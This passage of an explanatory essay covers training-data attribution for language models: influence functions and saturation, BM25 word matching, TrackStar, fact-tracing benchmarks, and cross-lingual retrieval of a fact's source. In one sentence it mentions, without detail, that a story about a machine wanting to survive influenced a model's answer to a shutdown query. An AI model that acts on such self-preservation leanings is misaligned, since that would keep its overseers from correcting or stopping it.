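The query gradient and the passage gradient each contain a factor equal to one minus the probability the model gives the correct token. The product of the two factors is 0.25 when that probability is 0.5 in both texts, but only 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, when it is 0.99 in both. The correction for curvature may offset some of the difference, but it isn't guaranteed to restore the original ranking.

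Saturation can therefore cause influence scores to rank the wrong passage first. By the end of training, a model assigns a high probability to "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of", so one more copy of the textbook sentence hardly changes the model. The same phrase is less probable in the sentence about the fire crew, so it produces a larger gradient there. The fire-crew sentence could outrank the textbook sentence even if the model learned the fact entirely from textbooks.

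Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how long a single training passage affects a model. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch and inserted a 194-token passage once, at step 200 of 9,536. For each of eight random seeds, they trained models that differed only in the inserted passage, including one about a real musician and one about an invented person.

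Fifty steps later, the models that had read either of these passages predicted it better than those that hadn't. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 nats for the one about the musician. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an influence score of 1 equals one nat. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect the advantage.

For the invented person, the final test could have detected an advantage of 0.025, so the effect had probably faded. For the musician, the test could detect only an advantage of 0.079 or more, so it would have missed the effect even if the effect hadn't faded.

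An influence score for the finished model would estimate the effect of training it on a passage now. That score could be clearly positive even if training on the same passage earlier had no detectable lasting effect. When a fact appears thousands of times, later passages can reinforce what the model learned from earlier ones, but the scores may then attribute that learning to the later passages.

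A passage's influence can change sign during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to learn the features of animals and plants. The network first separated animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. During the first stage, an example about a dog helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, the same example made learning about sparrows harder. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the pattern. The paper also reports sudden changes in influence in language models, but for structural features such as delimiters rather than for facts.

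Grosse and colleagues also warn that their method can't capture learning that requires several layers to change together, because it treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. Their example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

A connection between the Korean and English words for water might form in a similar way. The bilingual pages that helped build it could then get influence scores near zero, while any English chemistry passage that benefits from it would get a high score.

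If connections between languages form early, influence scores computed at the end of training miss the period that matters most. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that much of the transfer of facts between languages develops early in pretraining, although results in Russian and Chinese continued to improve. It also found that sharing a script helped transfer, so some facts do seem to carry over from one language to another.

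### Rising influence and weak transfer

The 2023 scores and the 2026 experiments are compatible, because a quantity can rise quickly and still be small. In the English–Arabic experiments, the value of a foreign exposure rose more than sixfold between the two model sizes, but only from 0.9 to 5.9 percent of the value of a native one.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Suppose Korean text alone gives a model a 95 percent probability of completing the Korean water query correctly, and adding English text raises this to 96 percent. The English text has a positive influence of about 0.01, but the model would recall the fact without it. To show that Korean recall depends on English, researchers would have to remove the English text and see whether the model fails.

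A model that knows the composition of water in both languages may well have learned it separately in each. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) examined mBERT, an older multilingual model, in 53 languages. It found that the model represented some facts independently in different languages, shared some across languages, and transferred others from one language to another.

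The results are hard to compare directly because the models differ in size. Gaber and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, while the 2023 influence scores cover models with up to 52 billion. The results agree for small models, with almost no cross-lingual influence at 810 million parameters and almost no transfer at 360 million. For models with 22 or 52 billion parameters, there are influence scores but no comparable experiments with controlled facts.

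This gap is the best argument that large models recall facts from foreign text. The controlled experiments may have stopped at just the model size where transfer begins to matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more internal features between languages than a smaller model does, and commercial models can answer many questions about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. If those facts are missing from the other languages' training text, transfer is already substantial.

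Alternatively, larger models may become better at using English to write Korean in general, while most facts remain tied to the language in which the models learned them. English chemistry passages would then make the Korean words for hydrogen and oxygen more likely without transferring the fact about water. Similarly, in the English–Arabic experiments, Arabic text slightly improved the smaller model's predictions of English but added almost nothing to its recall of facts in English. Even the 7-billion-parameter model transferred nothing between two copies of English that used separate tokens.

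For models of up to about 7 billion parameters, this second explanation fits better, because it accounts for both the rising scores and the failures of recall. The question is open for much larger models.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by computing influence scores and testing recall in the same models. They would train models of several sizes, up to at least 50 billion parameters, on English and Korean text. They would also train some models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, to separate the effect of size from that of the amount of training.

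The training text would include invented facts that appear only in English, only in Korean, or in both. Each English fact would have control passages with the same names, topic and sentence form but without the fact. The researchers would compute the influence of both sets of passages on Korean queries at several points during training, and train matching models without the passages that state the facts.

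If large models transfer facts from English to Korean, the English passages that state a fact should influence answers to Korean queries about it more than the control passages do, and this difference should grow with model size. Removing those passages from the training text should also make the model fail in Korean on facts that appear only in English. If larger models have only become better at Korean in general, influence should rise about equally for both sets of passages, and removing the factual ones should make little difference to Korean recall.

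The experiment should remove all the passages about a fact together, because the effect of removing only one may be too small to measure. It should include some real facts, such as the composition of water. If the model still gives the same answer in Korean after every English statement of such a fact is removed, the English statements influenced the answer but weren't necessary for it.

A full version would take a lot of compute. Nadkarni and colleagues' method, which edits and reruns only a stretch of training, would take much less. It would miss anything the model had learned before that stretch, so the researchers would need to use invented facts that first appear within it.

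## What word-matching search finds and what it misses

A word search takes much less computation than an influence calculation. It needs only an index of which passages contain which words, and no access to the model. In tests on English facts, it is also better than influence methods at finding a passage that states the fact. But the passages it finds change the model's answer less than those found by influence methods, and it can't find a source that shares no words with the query.

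### How BM25 scores a passage

The standard formula for word search is BM25, in which BM stands for "best matching". For a query Q and a passage D, the score is:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · (k₁ + 1) · f / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / L_avg))

The sum runs over the words t in the query, where f is the number of times t appears in the passage, L is the passage's length in words, and L_avg is the average passage length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. It is roughly ln(N / n), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain t.

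The fraction increases each time a word repeats in a passage, but by less with each repeat. It also lowers the scores of long passages, which are more likely to contain any given word by chance. The constants k₁ (typically 1.5) and b (typically 0.75) control these two effects, respectively. If a word appears once in a passage of average length, the fraction equals 1 and the word adds its IDF to the score.

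Suppose a corpus has a million passages with an average length of 11 words. "Is", "of" and "and" each appear in half of them, "water" in 20,000, "composed" and "oxygen" in 2,000 each, and "hydrogen" in 1,000. The three common words are then worth 0.7 each, "water" 3.9, "composed" and "oxygen" 6.2 each, and "hydrogen" 6.9. A search for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" gives these scores:

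| Passage | Query words it contains | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook sentence | All seven | 25.3 |
| Fire-crew sentence | water, hydrogen, and, oxygen | 15.2 |
| Formula sentence, with "water" in place of "H₂O" | water | 3.9 |
| Formula sentence | None | 0 |
| Korean sentence | None | 0 |

The misleading fire-crew sentence scores almost four times as high as a paraphrase that shares one word with the query. The Korean sentence ranks below even unrelated English passages. For example, a football report of average length that contains "is", "of" and "and" scores 2.1.

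A foreign passage can get a positive score if it shares names or numbers with the query. The French sentence "George Washington fut le premier président des États-Unis" matches "George" and "Washington" in the query about the first president. A French sentence about where he was born matches the same words, and BM25 doesn't measure which of the two states the fact. Korean text usually spells his name in Korean letters, which removes this match. Korean also attaches grammatical particles to the ends of words, so software that splits text only at spaces would treat "H₂O는" and "H₂O" as different words.

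BM25 also ignores word order. "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" gets the same score as the sentence that puts his name first. In the influence tests with this invented fact, the name-first version had much less influence.

### How word matching became the baseline

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE, a benchmark for fact tracing, and used BM25 as the baseline for other methods. They fine-tuned mT5, a 580-million-parameter model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each with a name hidden for the model to fill in. They then tested the tracing methods on facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterward. They counted a training sentence as a correct source for a fact if it expressed that fact.

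Scoring every sentence with gradients would have taken too long, so for each query the researchers ranked a smaller set of candidates. The set contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 sentences with the same answer as the query, and 100 random ones. This made the task easier for the other methods but not for BM25, because the set already included the incorrect sentences that BM25 ranks highest. Any method that did worse than BM25 here would also have done worse in a search of the full corpus.

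They measured success mainly by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each query, they took the rank of the first correct passage, divided 1 by that rank, and averaged the results:

MRR = (1 / |Q|) · Σ 1 / rank_q

Here |Q| is the number of queries. If the first correct passages for three queries rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53.

BM25, a word-matching search method, scored 0.776 without any tuning. The gradient method TracIn reached at most 0.624, a comparison of the model's internal states 0.643, and the two combined 0.677. The comparison worked best with internal states from the embedding layer, which is closest to the words. The researchers concluded that much of its success also came from matching words.

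A second dataset reduced word overlap by giving each of 5,000 invented entities several forms, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation two wordings. TracIn now had an MRR of 1.000, compared with 0.877 for BM25. The gap was larger across the top ten results, where 99.5 percent of TracIn's were correct but only 52 percent of BM25's. Each fact had an average of 62 correct training examples, so BM25 could usually find one that used the query's forms even though it missed many of the others.

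This second dataset also avoided saturation, so the reversal doesn't show how much of BM25's original lead came from shared words and how much from facts the model already partly knew.

BM25 kept its lead on real facts with newer models. *DATE-LM* reports a rerun with models that predict text from left to right, using ten supporting examples per query in a training set of 6,708. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, BM25 had an MRR of 0.850, while a method that compares internal states had 0.500. For Pythia with a billion parameters, BM25 had 0.680, while EK-FAC, the approximation behind the 2023 influence scores, had 0.197.

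*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) objects that all these methods look for similar passages rather than passages that support the claim. One query states that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's top result gives 221 million, which supports the claim, but its second result gives 95 million, which contradicts it.

Their alternative first groups the training sentences into clusters by meaning and has GPT-4 label each cluster with keywords. For each query, it picks the clusters whose keywords roughly match, and GPT-4 then judges whether each sentence in them supports the claim.

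They compared methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned passages that are correct) with recall (the share of correct passages that the method returns). On 100 FTRACE queries and a pool of 10,000 sentences, their method scored 0.72 and BM25 scored 0.40. On VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions that contains contradictory versions of facts, their method scored 0.91 and BM25 scored 0.55.

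When Chen and colleagues also ran the FTRACE queries through an automatic paraphraser, the share of BM25's top results that were correct fell from 83 to 62 percent. Their own method has a related weakness because its first stage relies on keywords. Even if GPT-4 had judged every sentence in the selected clusters perfectly, recall would have been only 0.83.

GPT-4 also missed some paraphrases. It rejected a sentence about the Premier of Taiwan as support for a claim about the President of the Executive Yuan because it failed to match the two titles for the same office. The method also doesn't use the model that gave the answer, so it can find statements of a fact but can't show which of them that model learned from.

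### Stating the fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues compared word matching with influence across a complete pretraining corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on English C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their 5,415 queries covered facts from rare to very common. One query was "Carleton College is located in the following country:", completed by "USA".

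For the comparison they developed TrackStar, an influence method cheap enough to apply to every passage:

1. Compute the gradients of the query and the passage, leaving out the parameters of the token embeddings.
2. Divide each number in a gradient by its typical size during training, which the training software has already recorded.
3. Compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
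4. Correct for curvature, and shrink the directions that the fact queries have in common, such as those that reflect the prompt's template.
5. Rescale both gradients to the same length and multiply them.

The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. The last step, rescaling, stops long passages with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also means a TrackStar score doesn't estimate how much a passage would change the completion's probability. Without the rescaling and the curvature correction, MRR on C4 fell from 0.338 to 0.003.

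The researchers used another language model to judge whether a retrieved passage supported the fact. When they checked 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, it was wrong about 13 percent and 11 percent of them. To measure influence, they averaged the tail-patch score, the gain in the answer's probability from one more training step, over the top ten passages. The table also includes embedding retrieval, which ranks passages by the similarity of vectors meant to represent their meaning. These are the results for the largest model:

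| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embedding retrieval | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. BM25 is therefore the better choice for checking whether a claim appeared in the training data, but not for finding which text would make the model more likely to state that claim.

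The tail-patch comparison favors TrackStar because both TrackStar and the tail-patch score use the finished model's gradients. Neither measures how a passage affected the model when it first appeared in training.

Saturation also explains part of the gap. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues split the facts by whether the model already got them right. For facts it got right, sentences that stated the fact had a tail-patch score of +0.32%, less than half of TrackStar's +0.69%. For facts it got wrong, such sentences scored +1.10%, much closer to TrackStar's +1.42%. Plainly stating a fact is therefore a fairly good way to teach it to a model that doesn't know it.

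BM25's passages scored less than half as much as TrackStar's in both groups, so saturation can't be the whole explanation. Word order may also contribute. BM25 ignores it, so a sentence that names the answer first scores as well as one that names it last, even though it does little to help a model that has to produce the answer last. Nobody has tested how much this matters, but splitting BM25's results by word order would be an easy check.

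### Larger models and shared words

TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. If those passages also use the query's words, word matching should get better at finding influential text as models grow.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that the most influential passages for larger models share fewer tokens with the query, but that trend was clearest for role-play and word problems. A story about a machine that wants to survive doesn't need any of the words in the shutdown query, while an English sentence that gives the country of Carleton College almost has to name both the college and the country.

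A larger model can therefore stop drawing on accidental matches and still draw on passages that share many words with the query. Suppose a small model draws on the fire-crew sentence to answer the water query, while a larger one draws on the textbook sentence. The textbook sentence states the fact, and it also shares more words with the query than the fire-crew sentence does, seven instead of four.

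The rise in MRR may also reflect how the researchers labeled the correct passages. They measured MRR on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences rather than on C4. If an article's abstract stated a fact, they counted any sentence in it that contained both names as a correct source, and they excluded matches on words such as "she". They acknowledge that this slightly favors word matching. A larger model might draw more on sentences that refer to the subject indirectly, but the labels leave those sentences out.

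The experiment can't show whether larger models draw more on foreign-language text, because the models trained on English C4. The corpus does contain some text in other languages. For a query about the language of "Présent", which the model wrongly answered with "English", one of TrackStar's top passages repeats a notice that an entry is available only in certain languages, with names such as "Deutsch" and "Polski". But a corpus like this contains very few facts that appear only in a foreign language, so BM25 scored 0.687 on a collection that lacked nearly all the foreign-language sources it would have missed.

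### What the tests reward

Most fact-tracing queries are short and contain at least one rare name, which suits BM25 well. When Chang and colleagues reworded their prompts, for example from "[name] was born in the city of:" to "The birthplace of [name] is", BM25's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences changed only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.603, because the names stayed the same and contributed most of the score.

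Chen and colleagues' automatic paraphraser hurt word-matching search much more, perhaps because it could change more than the phrase between two names. Neither experiment translated a name or replaced it with a description. A query about "the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German" would be a harder test than one that names Tobias Meister.

On C4, a language model judged the passages and could have accepted a paraphrase, so labels based on names don't explain BM25's lead there. MRR also favors word matching because it depends only on the rank of the first correct passage. If BM25 ranks the textbook sentence first, it gets a perfect score for the water query even if it misses a thousand paraphrases and every Korean page. The more often a corpus repeats a fact, the easier it is to find one copy in the query's words, and the less we can infer from that copy about the rest.

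Small candidate pools can instead make influence methods look better than they are. When Chang and colleagues tested an earlier gradient method called TRAK, its MRR was 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per query, but 0.001 in the full set of 19.6 million sentences.

Part of BM25's lead over gradient methods in earlier tests may also come from a fixable flaw in how those methods score long passages. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark called CATT, for which the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts and varied one feature of the training documents at a time. Repeating information across documents made tracing worse, as did adding misleading documents that shared words with the query. The evidence within a correct document was concentrated in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document diluted it. Using only the highest-scoring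 tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods.

### Filtering by words before measuring influence

Researchers sometimes save computation by computing influence only for passages chosen by word matching. Grosse and colleagues did this for some of their results, though they mostly searched unfiltered text. They ranked passages by TF-IDF, the family of formulas that includes BM25, and kept the top 10,000 for each query. Their version considers whether a word appears in a passage, but not how often it appears or how long the passage is. In the invented corpus, the fire-crew sentence would score 17.7 points and the Korean sentence zero.

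The Korean sentence would then never reach the influence calculation, because half a million English passages would rank above it just for containing the word "of". The filter would remove the formula sentence for the same reason. A study that filtered this way would find no influence from text entirely in Korean, however well the model connected the two languages.

A paraphrase that shares a few words with the query might pass the filter if its subject is rare but not if it is common. An obscure village might be named in only 50 passages, and the filter would keep all of them. Tens of thousands of passages mention water, but the filter keeps only 10,000. It would therefore make the influence of paraphrases look weakest for the facts that people restate most often.

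Grosse and colleagues warn that filtering significantly biases the results. If two queries lead to different influential passages, the difference could come from the model or from the filter.

The candidate sets that Akyürek and colleagues used also include BM25's top results, but they don't have this problem because the researchers added every sentence they knew to be correct. That works for a benchmark, where the correct sources are known in advance, but not for someone tracing an unknown source.

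### Reworded sources and near-copies

To make word matching less useful, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a corpus called FakeWiki from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They gave each article several kinds of companion documents:

- **Paraphrases** state the same facts in different words.
- **Camouflaged documents** hide the answers in an article on an unrelated topic, in wording that a simple keyword search should not find.
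- **Anti-documents** are near-copies of the original from which a language model has deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions.

The researchers continued training nine models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these texts. They asked the models questions with answers of at most five words and had each tracing method rank the documents by how well they supported the model's response. They also disguised the questions in four ways. A method succeeded if its top ten included the original article, a paraphrase or a camouflaged version. The anti-documents never counted as correct.

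If a search uses only the question, BM25 can score an anti-document, a near-copy that lacks the fact, above the original. Suppose someone shortens the textbook sentence to "Water is composed of two very common elements." In the invented corpus, a search for "Water is composed of" gives the original 11.5 points and the shortened version 13.1, because BM25 gives a higher score to the shorter of two passages with the same matches. Adding "hydrogen and oxygen" to the search raises the original to 25.3 and leaves the near-copy at 13.1. Including the answer helps rank the original above near-copies that lack the fact, but it doesn't help find a source that words the answer differently.

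Li and colleagues compared eleven standard search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines embedding retrieval with evidence from the model's internal states. ScoringModel is a small network that they trained to match responses with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of successful searches, averaged over the nine models. In the first column, the researchers picked the best standard method separately for each model and type of question:

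| Question | Best standard method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Wrapped in role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

All the methods did badly on indirect questions, including ScoringModel, which was trained for the task. ScoringModel also needs training examples with known sources. The researchers had these because they wrote the corpus, but a developer tracing facts in ordinary web text would first have to find some sources another way.

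Li and colleagues tested only one word-matching method, MinHash, so their study doesn't show how well BM25 would have done. MinHash estimates what share of their word sequences two texts have in common, and it succeeded at most 0.5 percent of the time. A short answer copied directly from an article is still a tiny share of that article, so MinHash would do badly even without paraphrasing. BM25 doesn't have this weakness because it looks for the query's words and gives extra weight to rare ones, such as invented names.

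The success rate also doesn't show how well a method finds reworded sources, because a method can succeed by finding the original article while missing every paraphrase. The researchers don't report separate results for each kind of document. Searching only the paraphrases would give a much clearer answer.

Li and colleagues report that ScoringModel's advantage on disguised questions was largest for the larger models, and suggest that larger models' internal states contain more information about sources. Their results support this explanation only weakly. Between Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, the advantage grew mostly because the standard methods did worse. ScoringModel's average success rate rose from 49.2 to 51.1 percent, while the best standard methods fell from 44.4 to 24.2 percent.

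### What a win for BM25 means

When BM25 beats an influence method at fact tracing, the corpus contains passages that state the facts in roughly the query's words, and BM25 ranks at least one of them near the top. This makes BM25 useful for checking whether a claim appeared in the training data or for finding a page to show a reader. Judging by the C4 numbers, it seems to work for most English facts about named people and places.

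BM25 doesn't use the model to rank passages, so it gives the same ranking for every model. A high rank therefore isn't evidence that a model learned the fact from that passage. Suppose one model learned the composition of water from English textbooks, and another learned it from Korean pages and transferred it to English. A search of the same corpus would return the same textbook sentence for both.

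Even when BM25 wins a comparison, the passages it missed may be important. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, the model still got most of its facts right. Similarly, if a developer deleted BM25's top results to remove an error, the model might still repeat it, because it could have learned the error from paraphrases, from translations or by combining other facts.

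A failed search can be more informative than a successful one. If BM25 finds no statement of a fact in the complete training corpus, even under alternative names and spellings, but the model still states it reliably, a lucky guess is unlikely. The model probably worked the fact out from other information or learned it from text that uses different words or another language.

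## Finding the source of a fact stated only in another language or wording

Suppose a model correctly answers an English question about an invented company, Dolmoe Precision, which makes accordion reeds. Everything the training data contains about the company is in Korean, but the investigator who wants to find the source doesn't know that. Four Korean documents contain the fact:

- **The directory entry:** "돌뫼정공은 아코디언 리드를 만든다", which means that Dolmoe Precision makes accordion reeds.
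- **The newspaper profile:** it shortens the company's name to 돌뫼 and describes the product as thin metal tongues that sound when air passes over them.
- **The trade-fair list:** it gives the product in Korean but the company's name in Latin letters, as "Tolmoe".
- **The repairer's blog post:** it recommends the accordion reeds from "the factory beside Gimje station" and never names the company.

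The investigator could be asking which documents state the fact, which ones affected the model, or whether the model would still recall the fact if it had been trained without them. The answers can differ. An English page about Italian accordions could affect the model without mentioning the company. The directory entry could affect it without being necessary, because the model might have learned the same fact from the newspaper profile.

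### Translating the question and the names

The investigator can start with word matching once the query and the documents are in the same language. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes three ways to do this with BM25: a person translates the query, a machine translates the query, or a machine translates the documents into the query's language.

Translating the documents seems to work better than translating the query. *CLIRudit* (2025) used English queries to find French academic documents, and translating the documents consistently gave better results when the search relied on matching words. But translating trillions of tokens of training text takes far more computation than translating one question, so our investigator translates the question.

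This can go wrong even with ordinary words. The Korean for "reed" is 갈대 for the plant and 리드 for the part of an instrument, and 리드 can also mean a lead in a race. The NeuCLIR track also used a method that keeps several possible translations of each word, weighted by probability, so a wrong first guess matters less.

Names are harder to match because the same name can be written in several ways. The Korean name 돌뫼정공 becomes "Dolmoe Jeonggong" in South Korea's official romanization and "Tolmoe Chŏnggong" in an older system, and a translator might turn it into "Stone Hill Precision". This is an old problem, and *Embedding Web-based Statistical Translation Models in Cross-Language Information Retrieval* lists "Yeltsin", "Jelzin" and "Eltsine" among the spellings of one Russian president's name. The translation model in *CLIRudit* sometimes changed even names that are spelled the same in English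 and French.

Software can generate some of these spellings, but not always the ones people use. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a study of names in Hindi and Marathi, compared automatic romanizations with Latin spellings that people had written. The automatic spellings averaged between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens per name and the human ones averaged 5.7, which suggests that many of the automatic spellings were unusual.

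Matching short strings of letters helps find variants nobody thought to list. "Dolmoe" and "Tolmoe" share three of their four three-letter sequences, but neither shares any with 돌뫼. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) combines this kind of matching with embedding retrieval, taking 30 candidates from each. Embeddings can connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City" but may miss a misspelling such as "Montegomery". Letter matching can catch the misspelling but may miss the abbreviation. Taking 60 candidates from embeddings alone gave the same average accuracy but missed more short names.

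A matching name still doesn't prove that a document is about the right company. A document that mentions 돌뫼, for example, could be about a hiking club with that name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a paper about people in the Mongol world, points out that transliteration can show that two strings may be the same name but not that they refer to the same person.

BM25 should rank the directory entry at or near the top if the query includes the full Korean name and the software separates that name from the particle 은. To find the newspaper profile reliably, the query must include the short name, and to find the trade-fair list reliably, it must include "Tolmoe". BM25 can find the blog post only through "accordion reeds", which also brings up every other Korean page about accordion repair.

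### Searching by meaning

A multilingual embedding model represents texts in many languages as vectors in the same space, so the vector for an English question can be close to the vector for a Korean answer. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that this approach consistently outperformed BM25 on both original and translated documents.

It can work well for English and Korean. Jang, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Korean-English Cross-Lingual Retrieval*, tested four embedding models on two benchmarks. The table gives the average nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when the relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results:

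| Embedding model | English query, English documents | English query, Korean documents |
|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 90.4 | 87.0 |
| multilingual-e5-base | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 89.5 | 84.3 |

These scores are for collections entirely in one language. A training corpus mixes languages, which makes the search much harder, because it has to rank the Korean directory entry against English pages about accordions.

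Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested this with collections that contained every document in both English and another language, though not Korean. They measured how far down the ranking they had to go to find both versions of the right document. For English questions and a collection of about 2,400 English and Arabic documents, the average was rank 106 with multilingual-e5-base and rank 20 with bge-m3. Further training on only 2,800 examples improved multilingual-e5-base's average to 19. In a test closer to the Dolmoe case, they removed only the version of the right document that was in the question's language. The models without the extra training had substantial difficulty ranking the foreign version first.

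Astaraki, Khodadad and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *ChemCLIR-Bench*, which tests searches of chemical patents in five languages, again without Korean. The best of eight models found 72 percent of the relevant patents in its top ten when the question and patent were in the same language, but 53 percent when they were not. When an English question required a German patent, the figure was 18 percent. On one of the two collections, another model fell from 73 percent within a language to 9 percent across languages, so a good score within one language does not guarantee a good score across languages. The larger collection had fewer than 24,000 documents. A training corpus can have billions, so many more wrong documents could rank above the right one.

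A simple remedy is to search each language separately. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) retrieved ten Arabic and ten English passages for every question instead of the best 20 overall, which improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percent with one embedding model and about 20 percent with another. Our investigator would run the question against the Korean documents alone. They would have to do the same for other languages, although the company's name is a strong hint about where to begin.

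Searchers should also write the name in Korean letters. *Lost in Transliteration* (2025) reports that common neural search models are not robust when a query is in the wrong script, so a search for "Dolmoe Jeonggong" may not find documents that use 돌뫼정공.

Embedding retrieval has a good chance of finding the newspaper profile, since it can match metal tongues with reeds. It is less suited to matching the company's name, because an embedding model whose training text never mentioned Dolmoe may represent it as little more than a Korean manufacturer, a description that fits many other pages.

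### Ranking the pooled candidates by influence

The investigator now has perhaps a few thousand candidates, few enough to compute an influence score for each. The scores can't recover a document that all the searches missed. In the patent tests, the best model placed a relevant foreign-language document in its top 100 for 78 percent of questions and in its top 1,000 for 93 percent, so reordering those 1,000 results could not have helped with the other 7 percent. Building the pool with BM25 alone would bring back the bias of filtering by words. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) points out the same bias in most tests of models that reorder search results.

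The influence scores also need a control. English pages about Italian accordions may rank first simply because they train the model to produce the words "accordion reeds", while the directory entry trains it to produce 아코디언 리드. The investigator therefore scores both the directory entry and a copy of it that names a different company. Suppose an English page scores 0.020, the directory entry 0.004 and the altered copy 0.001. The relevant evidence is the difference between the two Korean texts, because only the company's name has changed.

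Even so, the scores describe only the finished model, not how it learned the fact.

### Looking for exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that finds exact matches between a model's response and the model's entire training data. The largest model it supports, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

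The tool is fast because the researchers build a sorted index of the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, ordered alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find the longest match that starts at a given token of the response, the tool looks up where the response from that token onward would fall in this order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighboring entries, so a single lookup is enough.

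After doing this for every token, the tool discards matches contained in longer ones. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the response, favoring long matches with rare tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each match. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response together as the query.

For Dolmoe Precision, the tool might highlight "accordion reeds" and show pages about Italian instruments. It can't match the answer to the directory entry because the two have no words in common. Translating the answer into Korean first would help only if the translation happened to use the source's wording.

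Rewording within one language causes the same problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that method's, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

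Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response or as support for it. They chose exact matching because they consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens and assume texts that share words with the response are likely to have influenced it. In the Dolmoe case, that assumption would lead to the wrong documents.

The investigator can still use the underlying index to count how often 돌뫼정공, "Dolmoe", "Tolmoe" and any other spelling occur in the whole corpus, provided that the tokenizer splits each name the same way every time. Unlike an embedding search, which always returns something, an exact search can also show that a name is missing, but only in the spellings the investigator tries.

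### Inferring a source from absence

An investigator who finds no English page about the company might infer that the model learned the fact from Korean, but the lack of a page does not prove it. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba used this kind of reasoning in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*. They had mBERT fill in blanks, such as the kind of music the Beatles play, and looked at which internal units were most active when it answered correctly. When the blank was where William Pitt the Younger worked, the patterns of activity were similar in English and German, as they were in Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other.

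They called a fact independent if the languages used different units for it. If the languages used the same units, the fact could be either shared or transferred. A shared fact was one the model had learned in each language and then connected, while a transferred fact had passed from one language to another. To identify transfer, they searched the Wikipedia text in each language for passages that named both the subject and the answer. If they found none and the model still answered correctly, they took this as a sign of transfer.

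Many of these facts were easy to guess, such as that Sega Sports R&D belongs to Sega or that someone called Go Hyeon-jeong speaks Korean. Some harder facts remained in languages such as Albanian and Slovenian. The researchers' example of a harder fact is that the series *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC, but even that has only a few plausible answers. They concluded that transfer occurs but is limited.

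*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* applied similar reasoning to OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English. The researchers tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The model was more likely to recall facts that appeared in more documents, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer.

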